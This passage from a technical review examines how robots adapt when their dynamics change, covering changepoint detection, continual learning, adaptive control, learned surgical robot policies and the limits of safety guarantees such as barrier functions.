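| Original policy, no learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, learning in batches | 41% (11%) | 6% (1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Streaming with Adam | 19% (8%) | 11% (3%) | 3% (0%) |
| Streaming with AdaptiveObGD | 97% (75%) | 66% (18%) | 37% (10%) |
| The same, with layer normalization | 86% (54%) | 85% (44%) | 68% (28%) |

The averages matter more for a working robot than the highest rate, which is the best of about 150 tests in each run, because a deployed robot would not detect when it had reached its peak. The practice time is also long, since 1.5 million steps would take more than eight hours at 50 steps per second, the rate Dai and colleagues used. The slippery floor is hard to relate to a real one because the paper gives its friction coefficient as −1.8, and real coefficients cannot be negative.

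Other tasks went less well. A simulated arm had to push a cube to a goal that had moved. With the best method, its success rate rose to 78% but then fell to about 20%. A humanoid with impaired joints had to move a box between tables, and its success rate rose from 8% to only 25% at best. The robots never returned to their original conditions, so the study did not test whether they had kept their old skills.

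### Detecting a change

A robot that stores its data needs to know when those data have become misleading. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, detects this from the prediction errors of the robot's own dynamics model, using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. If $z_t$ is the latest error, measured in standard deviations above the recent average, the test keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

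and reports a change when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Yang uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 8$. A single error five standard deviations above average adds 4.5, and the total falls back to zero over the next nine normal readings. If the errors stay two standard deviations above average, each adds 1.5, and the test reports a change at the sixth. A lower threshold would be faster but would cause more false alarms.

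The test uses a recent average, so gradual changes in the error during normal learning do not trigger it. It may miss slow wear for the same reason. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

Yang tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker after either gravity doubled or the motors lost half their strength. The robot never recovered when it kept all of its roughly 150,000 stored transitions, but it recovered quickly when it kept only the newest 10,000. Starting again with a new dynamics model eventually worked about as well, but the return was lower at first. In these comparisons, the robot was told when the change happened. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the detector found the change within 200 to 1,000 simulation frames in all three runs, with no false alarms beforehand.

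Keeping old data is sometimes better than deleting it. When gravity rose by only half, the robot that kept everything recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that deleted its old data reached about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid. A detector should therefore also help the robot judge how large the change is, which resetting on a fixed schedule cannot do.

A robot can also reduce the influence of old data without deleting them. Suppose a drone has estimated its payload from 100 equally accurate readings and then drops the payload. Ten new readings would make up only 9% of the combined estimate. If the drone first cuts the weight of its old estimate to 1% of its previous value, the new readings make up 91%.

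*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to update the last layer of a dynamics model. The system tracks several possible histories of when changes occurred, so it need not commit to one after a single odd reading. In a test, a physical quadrotor flew a figure eight and dropped its swinging payload halfway. The quadrotor recovered faster and followed the path more accurately with *ARCADE* than with the comparison methods. The rest of the network stays frozen, so the system can adapt only to changes that the frozen part can represent.

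Adaptation is easier when the designer knows every possible condition. In *BAPR*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) simulated a two-legged runner whose motors switched among four known patterns of reversed commands. Their system typically recognized a switch after three steps and reversed the affected commands, so the policy didn't have to change. It has no correction for a pattern outside those four. The system beat SAC in seven of ten training runs, with an average return of 3,297 compared with SAC's 2,287.

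All these detectors work only if the change affects the robot's data. If a robot's present task never uses its wrist, a weak wrist motor won't show up in the data, even though the next task may need the wrist. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, therefore have the robot test its joints deliberately and compare each response with those expected from a healthy and a faulty motor. In one set of simulations, their method found 76% of such faults, compared with 60% for the next best method. On a simulated humanoid, it found only about 17%. Before the robot starts its next task, the method estimates whether the robot can still do it and switches to a fallback policy if the estimate is too uncertain.

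### Forgetting what may be needed again

Suppose a walking policy has one adjustable number, its stride length, and the best stride is 50 cm on hard floor and 30 cm on sand. After enough practice on sand, the stride is 30 cm, and the robot walks badly when it returns to hard floor. A neural network has enough weights to store both strides, but training only on sand does nothing to preserve the one for hard floor. The resulting loss of skill is called catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect of task similarity on forgetting as an open problem.

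A replay buffer protects old skills because it mixes old experience into training. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on a parking task whose conditions changed. SAC, which uses a replay buffer, appeared to forget less than PPO. An algorithm that learned a dynamics model showed no direct advantage.

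The old data that kept Yang's walker from recovering can therefore be useful if the old conditions return, as when a wet floor dries. While the floor is wet, a wheeled robot should not use its dry-floor data to predict its grip. Separate models or a context input can keep the two sets of data apart, as long as the robot can recognize which condition it is in.

Ordinary experience replay may also be too weak. *ACCRUE* (2026) tests methods for teaching a sequence of tasks to large pretrained robot models. In one sequence, final performance across the tasks was 0.61 with ordinary replay and 0.96 with the paper's method, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

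*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) shows how a walking robot can cautiously update a network that learns from its footsteps which terrain it can cross. After 50 new training samples, the robot trains a candidate network in the background on those samples and up to 150 older ones. It stores at most 1,000 samples and keeps rare steps where a foot slipped badly, so that ordinary steps do not crowd them out. Before replacing the current network, the robot tests the candidate on separate samples, never used for training, to check that it still works on earlier terrain.

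Another remedy is to penalize large departures from the old behavior. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned a natural gait from demonstrations and then trained further for slippery and uneven ground. That training degraded the gait, so the dissertation's method balances trial and error against continued imitation of the demonstrations.

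A policy can adapt to new conditions without forgetting how to handle the old ones. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), policies adapted to increasingly severe changes, then returned to flat ground with their adapted weights fixed, and immediately performed as well as the original policy. But adding safety limits can make forgetting worse, as *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found when it compared safe learning methods with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

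### Adaptive control

Control engineers have worked on machines with uncertain and changing behavior for about seventy years, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). Classical adaptive control starts with equations whose form is known and adjusts only the unknown numbers in them.

Suppose a 1 kg cart has to hold a fixed speed on a slope of unknown steepness. Let $e$ be its speed minus the desired speed, $u$ the motor's force and $d$ the constant pull of the slope. The speed error then changes at the rate $\dot e = u + d$. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat d$ of the pull and uses two rules:

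$$u = -k e - \hat d, \qquad \dot{\hat d} = \lambda e$$

If the cart is too fast, the motor brakes and the estimated pull rises. To prove that this works, combine the speed error and the estimation error in one quantity:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda} (d - \hat d)^2$$

Substituting the two rules gives $\dot V = -k e^2$, so $V$ never increases, and it falls whenever the speed is wrong. The speed error therefore shrinks to zero, however steep the slope is.

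The proof assumes that $d$ is constant. If the slope changes, $\dot V$ gains the term $(d - \hat d)\,\dot d / \lambda$, which can be positive. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that guarantees for constant parameters do not carry over unchanged when the parameters vary. If they vary at a limited rate, the theory guarantees that the error stays within some bound, but not that it disappears.

A controller can also follow its target without learning the correct parameters. If a cart with unknown mass and friction always travels at the same speed, its controller can't learn the mass, which affects the motion only when the speed changes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that accurate estimates typically require persistent excitation, which means motion varied enough to identify every unknown, although many adaptive controllers can guarantee good tracking without it.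 Like the unused wrist, a wrong estimate may matter only when the task changes.

A recent example allows a more flexible unknown term. Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025), in *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, control a simulated Go2 using the known physics of a rigid body pushed by four feet. They add a learned function $h$ for whatever those equations leave out:

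$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + B_t u_t + h(z_t)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the body's position, orientation and velocities, $u_t$ contains the forces at the feet, and $B_t$ converts those forces into changes in motion. The inputs $z_t$ include the velocities and tilt. The learned function is a weighted sum of 50 fixed random functions, so only the weights have to change.

The controller repeats this cycle 200 times a second. It plans 0.6 seconds ahead using its current estimate of $h$ and applies the first set of foot forces. It then subtracts the motion predicted by the known equations from the motion it observes, and uses the difference to adjust the weights by one gradient step. The robot needs no earlier training data and starts adapting immediately.

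On a 20° slope, with a constant extra force equal to the weight of 8 kg, learning reduced the position error by 67%. Its advantage over a simpler adaptive method, which estimates one constant disturbance, was at most 21%. The controller could still fail on rough ground when forces exceeded the weight of 4 kg, because of sudden changes in foothold or unexpected contacts.

Zhou and colleagues give a bound on regret compared with a controller that knows $h$ in advance. Apart from constant factors, it is

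$$T^{3/4} + \sqrt{T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert^2}$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the part of the motion that neither the known equations nor the learned function can represent. If $\epsilon_t$ is zero, as they assume, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. If it always has size 0.1, the second term is $0.1\,T$, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss will shrink. The proof also assumes that the estimated system is stable.

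Another program sets the timing and placement of the robot's steps, so the controller can adjust how hard each foot pushes but cannot produce a new three-legged gait after a leg breaks. The policy that learned by streaming could change its movements more freely, but it needed far more practice and had no comparable guarantee.

Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) combine adaptive control with reinforcement learning in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*. A fast adaptive controller makes the machine behave like a reference system, while a reinforcement learning policy directs it toward better performance. They prove that the combination is stable for two classes of systems with unknown parameters. The policy can keep working without retraining if the reference system matches the policy's training conditions and the adaptive controller's equations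 allow for the change in conditions.

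## Surgical robots: tissue that deforms, is cut and cannot be reset

A robot needs new experience to adapt to new conditions. A walking robot can usually get it by trying again, but a surgical robot often cannot. If it tears a blood vessel or cuts the wrong tissue, it must make its next attempt on a patient who is now injured.

The difficulty is clearest in tissue retraction, where an instrument grasps tissue and pulls it aside so the surgeon can see or cut what lies behind it. Several research groups have tried to automate this task, and they differ mainly in what they assume the robot knows about the tissue.

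### Why one image does not fix the outcome of a pull

Soft tissue carries a memory of how it was stretched. *Mechanomedicine in digestive surgery*, a review, explains that the gut wall stiffens sharply as its crimped fibers straighten, and that its tension falls over time if it stays at the same length. The second effect is stress relaxation. In a simple model, the force $t$ seconds after a quick stretch of length $x$ is

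$$F(t) = x\,(k_1 + k_2\, e^{-t/\tau})$$

Here $k_1$ is the stiffness that lasts, $k_2$ is the stiffness that fades, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it fades. Suppose both stiffnesses are 0.1 newtons per millimeter. A quick 10 mm pull produces a force of 2 newtons, which falls toward 1 newton if the instrument then holds still. The tissue's length doesn't change during this time, so a camera image may not change either.

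Now suppose the robot quickly pulls another 5 mm, which adds 1 newton. The total is 3 newtons if the tissue was freshly stretched and 2 newtons if it had relaxed. If the tissue tears at 2.5 newtons, the pull tears it only if it was freshly stretched, even though the image is the same in both cases. A record of the instrument's recent movements would help, as it does with motor lag, because the effect of an old stretch fades. A force sensor would also distinguish the two cases.

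Other hidden quantities, such as the strength of a particular patient's tissue, do not fade. In *Measurement of the Physical Properties during Laparoscopic Surgery Performed on Pigs*, a surgeon pulled on vessels with forceps that measured force. The renal artery withstood about 3 newtons of pull and the renal vein about 2. A patient's age or medical history may change these properties, according to the study.

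Larger structures vary too. *Retraction mechanics of Finochietto-style self-retaining thoracic retractors* reports 24 chest openings in cadavers and live animals, with peak forces from 118 to 470 newtons and ruptures in 12 of them. The openings also differed in width and duration, so differences in tissue explain only part of the range in force.

The camera may also not show where tissue is attached. A fold of bowel lying loosely on another organ can look the same from the front as one stuck to it by scar tissue. A gentle pull would help to tell them apart.

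Breathing moves organs back and forth, and a single image does not show which way they are moving. Blood and smoke can block the view altogether, and the robot then has to remember where a vessel was and account for any movement since.

Cutting tissue permanently changes how it responds to force. Suppose three attachments share a pull of 3 newtons equally, each carrying 1 newton. After the surgeon cuts two of them, the same pull puts all 3 newtons on the last one. Even if the state included every cut and attachment, the robot could not observe them all. It also cannot practice on the uncut tissue again.

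### Retraction with known anatomy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (Qian and Ren, 2023) reviews work from 2018 to 2023, in which the state often included only the robot's pose and its target, not the tissue. The review also shows how much patients can differ. A policy that steered an ultrasound probe toward a view of the spine succeeded 92% of the time within the same patients and 46% of the time across different ones.

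In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to lift fat off a simulated kidney and expose a tumor. The policy's inputs were whether the gripper was open, the positions of the instrument's tip and its current target, and the distance between them. The team assumed that preoperative data would give the locations of the tumor and organs. No input described the shape, tension or attachments of the fat.

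The policy was trained with PPO and could move the tip by 0.5 mm along each axis at every step. Its reward rose as the tip approached the tumor and, after the grasp, the position for holding the fat. One version, Safe-PPO, was also penalized whenever the tip left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ.

The team then used formal verification, which proves a statement about every input in a range instead of checking a sample of test runs. Each statement had the form

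$$x_0 \in [a_0,b_0],\ \dots,\ x_n \in [a_n,b_n] \;\Rightarrow\; y_j > y_i$$

The $x$ values are the network's inputs, $y_i$ is its score for a move that would leave the workspace, and $y_j$ is its score for another move. If the statement holds, the network ranks the other move higher throughout that range.

The method calculates the lowest and highest score each move can have. Suppose a dangerous move scores $2x$ and a safe one scores $x+1$, with $x$ between 0 and 0.6. The dangerous score lies between 0 and 1.2 and the safe one between 1 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which move scores higher. Splitting the range of $x$ at 0.3 solves this. For $x$ up to 0.3, the dangerous score is at most 0.6 and the safe score at least 1. For larger $x$, the dangerous score is at most 1.2 and the safe score at least 1.3, so the safe move always scores higher across the full range.

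The method measures a violation rate, the share of inputs in the range for which the network chooses the dangerous move. Averaged over 11 workspace limits, this rate was 3.07% for Safe-PPO and 27.02% for a policy trained without the penalty. The two policies exposed the tumor about equally well.

Safe-PPO violated only two of the limits. Its average violation rate was low, but the rate was 24.4% on the side toward the spine, one of the hardest obstacles.

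The proof covers the network's choices but not what the tissue does afterward. It assumes the inputs are accurate and the workspace is in the right place, although breathing or an earlier cut could move the organs. Pore and colleagues also deliberately ignored contact with soft tissue near the target. A policy with a violation rate of zero could therefore still tear the fat.

The paper describes the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but the rate measures a share of possible inputs rather than a share of time. A robot that spent half its time in the unsafe 3% of inputs would choose wrongly half the time. Safe-PPO rarely entered the unsafe part in 1,000 simulated runs, which is reassuring for that simulation but is little evidence of how it would behave in a patient.

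### Retraction from camera images

*Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (Scheikl, Tagliabue et al., 2024) treats tissue retraction as a POMDP because a camera cannot show the full state of soft tissue. The policy received the four most recent images and chose the gripper's velocity. It trained with PPO in simulation, then controlled a da Vinci Research Kit that had to grasp a silicone sheet and lift it to reveal a red marker.

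Simulated images look different from real ones, so the team trained a second network to make them look real. They used its output to train the policy, which reached a 100% success rate in simulation. So did another policy trained on the original simulated images. The team then tested both on the physical robot from 32 starting positions:

| Images used in training | Images used on the robot | Successes |
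|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 32 of 32 |
| Translated | Simulated, then translated | 25 of 32 |
| Translated | Real | 16 of 32 |
| Translated | Real, then translated | 13 of 32 |

In the first two tests, the simulation copied the position of the physical gripper and showed the policy a simulated sheet. The perfect score therefore shows that the policy could cope with the physical arm's movements, including any cable errors, but not that it could handle real material. With real images, the robot ran out of time or pushed too hard on the sheet before grasping it in 13 of the 16 failures. In the other three, it grasped the sheet but did not expose the marker.

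Giving the policy images, as the study does, is a clear advance on giving it the tip's position, because images show how the sheet is deforming. But four recent images cannot show a hidden attachment or how long the sheet has been under tension. The policy also needed little of this information, because the sheet's attachments and the target were the same in every run. Scheikl and colleagues acknowledge that attachments change during a real dissection.

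### Why robots do not practice on patients

That policy trained for ten million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per attempt, so it made at least 10,000 attempts. It learned to complete the task fairly early, but with many collisions and departures from the workspace. These errors became rarer only as the team increased the penalties. On patients, the early attempts would cause injuries, and nobody could restore the tissue for the next attempt.

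Simulation avoids this. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Long and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, then used them for retraction, gauze picking and clipping in a live animal. But *SurgVIL* (2026) notes that robust transfer from simulation to real surgical robots remains difficult.

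Many researchers therefore use imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce what a surgeon did in each recorded situation. The robot does not have to make dangerous mistakes to learn, and the usual form of the method has no value function, so it avoids the errors that bootstrapping spreads. But it needs recordings of surgeons, which are scarce. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives as reasons ethical and regulatory limits, the cost of surgeons and operating rooms, and the fact that nobody can repeat an operation just to collect data.

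### Whether imitation escapes the problem

Imitation still requires an input that determines the right action. Suppose a surgeon stretches some tissue, waits ten seconds for it to relax, and then pulls further. A camera taking ten images a second records 100 nearly identical images during the wait, and only the last is followed by a pull. A policy that sees only the current image and reproduces these proportions will pull with a probability of 1% at each step. About one time in ten, it will pull within the first second, while the tension is still high.

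Like the people who demonstrated tasks for Zeng and colleagues' robot arms, surgeons use information that the camera does not record. They remember how the tissue responded earlier, may have studied scans of the patient, and can feel some resistance through hand-held instruments.

One way to supply some of this memory is to divide an operation into stages. The hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for gallbladder removal. One level plans the next step and gives it as a written instruction, and another turns that instruction and the camera images into movements. According to *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), SRT-H was trained on 16,506 recordings of 17 subtasks, about 18 hours in total. The recordings included recoveries from mistakes as well as smooth performances.

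Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on gallbladders removed from pigs. A version without cameras on the instruments' wrists succeeded in seven of nine trials across two clipping tasks and one cutting task. Each trial tested a single step rather than a whole operation. The full system used these cameras, which Mazza and colleagues consider often impractical in keyhole surgery. The pig organs also had no blood flow or breathing motion.

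Mazza and colleagues needed only 120 recordings for a narrower task, in which a robot assistant grasps a section of bowel and holds it taut while a surgeon works. Their policy receives one pair of images from a two-lens endoscope and no history. Part of the network estimates which of five phases the task has reached, such as grasping or maintaining tension, and combines the outputs of smaller networks trained for each phase.

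This policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on an artificial bowel, compared with 10 of 20 for a similar network without the separate phases. It also succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on pig bowel without further training.

In these experiments, one moment's images showed what to do next because a surgeon, who could remember earlier steps, was taking part. The surgeon's instrument was in view and triggered most of the changes of phase. For example, the robot held the bowel still until the surgeon grasped the other end. The robot also had no measurement of tension and pulled until the bowel looked straight. In preliminary tests on live pigs, some grasps failed because depth information was missing.

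### An appendectomy on four rabbits

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues went further and let a learned policy cut living tissue. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix from four live rabbits, about 135 minutes of data. In most recordings, the surgeon rehearsed the cut without electric current. A policy trained on the data then controlled two robot arms, one holding a grasper and the other an electrosurgical instrument that cuts with current.

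The policy received images and instrument positions covering only 0.2 seconds, which is too short to show how far the operation has progressed. The team therefore gave the policy the current phase as an extra input: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. A separate network was supposed to estimate the phase from recent video. On the live rabbits, its estimate matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of steps, so the surgeon supplied the phase by pressing a key.

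In simulation, the policy reached the appendix and closed the instrument on it in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in 25% when given a phase estimated from video. This drop does not prove that the policy needed the phase, because a weaker policy did about as well without any phase input. Yee and colleagues conclude that the main danger is a wrong phase.

The policy completed the operation in three of four new rabbits, controlling the instruments for 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one robot arm in an awkward position, and a joint-limit check stopped it before the policy acted. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week, and the team found no visible abnormality.

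The policy therefore succeeded all three times it acted, while the whole system succeeded in three of four tests. Four tests are too few to show much about reliability. A policy that works only half the time would have a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. For the whole system's success rate, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. All the tests took place on one day, and a surgeon positioned the instruments, supplied the phase and could take over at any moment.

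The trial shows that a policy trained by imitation can cut tissue in a live animal, but it cannot show how often the policy would injure an animal or whether it could manage without the surgeon's memory of what had already happened.

The development work may be more informative than the success rate. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs and found that a policy's error on recorded data was a poor guide to safety. As they let training adjust more of the image-processing network, this error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous sideways deviation at the instrument's entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The recordings contain only situations that surgeons reached, and a policy's small mistakes can lead it into others.

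More input can also mislead a policy. The team left out how far the instrument's jaws were open because, with that input, the policy learned that closed jaws should keep closing. The jaw opening is part of the state, but in recordings it also predicts the surgeon's next action, so a network can copy the pattern without learning when to grasp.

### Learning from failed insertions

*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a system that repeatedly improves policies using physical experiments. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and revises software, analyzes the results of each batch of trials and prepares the next policy. People decide whether to run that policy. They also label the outcomes and can stop the robot.

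The task was to steer a motorized endoscope through a 10 mm opening in a silicone model. The first policy combined two skills from existing recordings, turning toward a target and moving forward. It failed in all 16 physical attempts, although the recordings had seemed to support the combination, and the operator had to use the emergency stop every time. In a typical attempt, the endoscope lunged forward after 0.15 seconds. The recordings contained no abrupt switches from one skill to the other.

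The agent then developed a different policy through four generations:

| Policy | Successful insertions | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| First combination of skills | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| Generation 1 | 2 of 21 | 5 |
| Generation 2 | 8 of 21 | 0 |
| Generation 3 | 14 of 21 | 0 |
| Generation 4 | 17 of 21 | 0 |
| Repeated training on successes only | 3 of 21 | 0 |

From the third generation on, the training data included failures. The agent set the recorded forward movement to zero near the end of failed attempts and wherever the endoscope had moved forward while bending sharply, so that the policy could learn when to stop advancing. This probably helped, but Ng and colleagues also changed the instructions and control settings between generations, so comparing them does not show how much of the gain came from the failures.

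The robot then had to use the final policy to pass through windpipes from slaughtered pigs. In the larger of two comparisons, it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts across three specimens, while the other automatic methods succeeded in between 2 and 7. An experienced human operator and a novice each succeeded in all 21. The policy failed five times even though the tissue, unlike a living patient's, did not move with breathing or bleed.

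The study also shows why low error on recordings can be misleading. A test program that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded action had a lower error than the best policy at that stage. It could not have controlled a robot, because it needed a person to supply the correct action at every step. Giving an imitation policy more history can encourage it to copy previous actions in the same way. History did help Zeng and colleagues' robot arms, so the risk depends on how the policy uses that history.

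The team could use physical trial and error here because they could withdraw the endoscope and start again. An appendix can be removed only once, and even in the windpipes, repeated attempts could not reproduce the differences between many patients.

### Testing in a replica

A realistic simulation could expose a policy to many more situations without risking a patient. Zbinden and colleagues built one by training a video model on recordings from the da Vinci Research Kit. The model receives an image and a sequence of instrument movements, and generates the next 12 images. The policy chooses its next movements from the last image, and the cycle repeats. People or another network then classify the resulting video as a success or failure.

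To check these assessments, the team compared simulated and physical results for three policies, each at two stages of training, on four suturing tasks. The simulated and physical success rates had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation varied by task, from 0.47 for handing over a needle to 0.84 for tying a knot.

The replica overestimated the robot's success rates by an average of 14 percentage points, partly because it sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. When the team trained the replica without recordings of failures, the gap grew to 32.5 points. A constant bias would not affect which policy ranked first, so such a replica can help researchers choose what to test next, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a policy is safe enough to use.

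For the version of SRT-H without wrist cameras, the replica predicted eight successes in nine trials, and the physical robot succeeded in seven. This is encouraging, but nine trials of one policy are too few to show that the replica is accurate for gallbladder surgery.

The replica also makes the Markov assumption, because each new prediction starts from a single image that the model treats as the full state. That image does not show whether tissue has just been stretched or has had time to relax, so the model must predict the same range of outcomes for both. A policy that ignores this difference could therefore do well in the replica and badly on a patient.

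Physics-based simulators can track tension, but they need the right tissue properties. Yee and colleagues used typical soft-tissue stiffness values without fitting them to their specimen. Their simulator was too pessimistic about dangerous deviations at the entry point, predicting them in 19% of runs with the chosen policy, while none occurred in 15 sessions on a rabbit cadaver. They sensibly used the simulator to compare designs and then tested the chosen one physically.

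Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University makes a similar case for digital replicas of operating rooms. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports that his team used one to prepare a humanoid robot to clear away bottles after an operation, then tested it in a physical mock room. Unberath argues that a robot that makes its own decisions needs testing across the range of anatomies and situations it may encounter, while a machine following a fixed plan can be judged largely on its precision.

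### Who is in control today

Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Even striking demonstrations can involve little autonomy. Human surgeons remotely controlled a humanoid robot that removed a pig's gallbladder in 2026, according to Shi (2026) in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*.

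Better sensors are reaching surgeons before autonomous policies do. Nordqvist reports that the da Vinci 5 received European clearance for force feedback in September 2026. Force measurements could also help a future policy tell freshly stretched tissue from relaxed tissue, but they would not reveal an attachment the robot had not yet pulled on.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 50 robotic systems (RAPS, *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*). It issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). In December, it held a two-day workshop on robotic devices with autonomous or remote-control capabilities, announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). The weight that simulated tests should carry is still under discussion.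 Industry and patient groups want the final guidance to address questions about both simulation and animal testing (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*).

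## Why safety guarantees fail with the Markov assumption

Before a robot works near people, its makers usually have to show that it is safe. They may offer a mathematical proof about a particular model, tests under particular conditions, or both. If the model leaves out part of the state, or the dynamics change after the tests, the robot can become dangerous even though the proof is still correct.

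### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds costs to the usual rewards, such as a cost of 1 for each collision, and sets a limit $d$ on each. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected discounted cost within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

This guarantee limits only the average over many runs. Suppose the limit allows one collision per hundred runs, ignoring the discount, and the floor is wet in one run out of a hundred. A policy that collides once in each run with a wet floor, and never otherwise, meets the limit. If a pipe bursts and the floor stays wet all day, the same policy collides in every run that day.

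Many training methods multiply the safety cost by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is over its limit. *Safe Online Decision-Making for Non-Stationary Systems* (Ding, 2023) points out that the best weight is constant in a stationary environment but shifts when the environment changes. A weight that made the robot careful enough on a dry floor may be too small on a wet one. Ding's algorithms allow the dynamics, rewards and constraints to vary, but some of the results require a known limit on the total change, and robot builders rarely know in advance how much floors and motors will change.

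### Shields and barrier functions

A shield is a filter between the policy and the motors that lets an action through only if the robot can still avoid every forbidden state afterward. For example, a correct shield would block an action that leaves the robot rolling toward a staircase too fast to stop, even though the robot has not fallen yet. If its model is right, a shield prevents every violation, even during training, whereas a cost limit restricts only the average cost.

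For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. In the simplest version given by AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, every command must satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(x_k)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $h$ can lose at most a fifth of its value in one step, so it can approach zero but never cross it. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe, as long as a permitted command exists at every step.

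The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the policy's command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the continuous-time version, in which finding this command is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that a computer can often solve fast enough to control a robot.

The condition depends on the next state, $x_{k+1}$, which the filter has to predict from a model of the dynamics. There may also be no permitted command, because safety requirements can conflict with the limits of the motors (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*).

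### Four premises

The argument "this policy was shown to be safe, so it will be safe in use" relies on four premises:

1. The dynamics in use match those in the proof or the tests.
2. The robot's observations are enough to judge whether it is in danger.
3. The robot's estimate of its own error covers the true dynamics.
4. Adapting to new conditions does not itself create danger.

The last two matter most when engineers try to repair the first by letting the robot estimate its dynamics or keep learning.

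### Braking on the wrong floor

A robot that brakes as hard as its grip allows stops in a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Suppose a robot is driving toward a shelf at 2 m/s and estimates the friction at 0.75, the average it got earlier by mixing old dry-floor readings with new wet-floor ones. It expects to stop in 0.27 m and keeps 0.4 m clear, almost half as much again. But the true friction is 0.3, so it needs 0.68 m. Even if it brakes immediately, it hits the shelf at about 1.3 m/s.

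A barrier function computed with the wrong friction does not prevent the collision. Let $h$ be the clear distance minus the stopping distance. The robot calculates $h$ as 0.13 m. At 100 commands per second, one more step at full speed moves the robot 2 cm forward and lowers $h$ to 0.11 m. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the lowest permitted value is 0.10 m, so the filter lets the robot keep going. With the true friction, $h$ is −0.28 m, and no command can prevent the collision.

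*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage et al., 2026) reports the same kind of failure in simulated car racing. With a filter based on a simplified model that did not match the car, 29% to 35% of runs were unsafe. The paper's filter learns the dynamics from data and counts a state as safe only if at least one emergency maneuver, simulated with the car's steering and braking limits, would avoid a collision. At 4 m/s, the planner was unsafe on 12 of 200 new layouts without this filter and on none with it.

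### Choosing among many models

One way to repair the first premise is to keep several models and use recent movements to identify which ones fit. AL-Sunni and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to descend through five gates between obstacles. The sideways wind reversed without warning, and an unknown load raised the drone's mass by 30%.

Their system keeps 11,341 candidate models with different winds, drag and loads. At every step, it checks how well each model would have predicted the last five movements, which take 0.1 seconds, and gives the best one to the filter. It can also keep every model that fits nearly as well and allow only commands that are safe under all of them. The team flew each version from 26 starting positions:

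| Filter | Stayed safe | Safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
| Three other adaptive filters | 62–88% | 62–88% |
| Worst-case filter | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or load | 46% | 0% |

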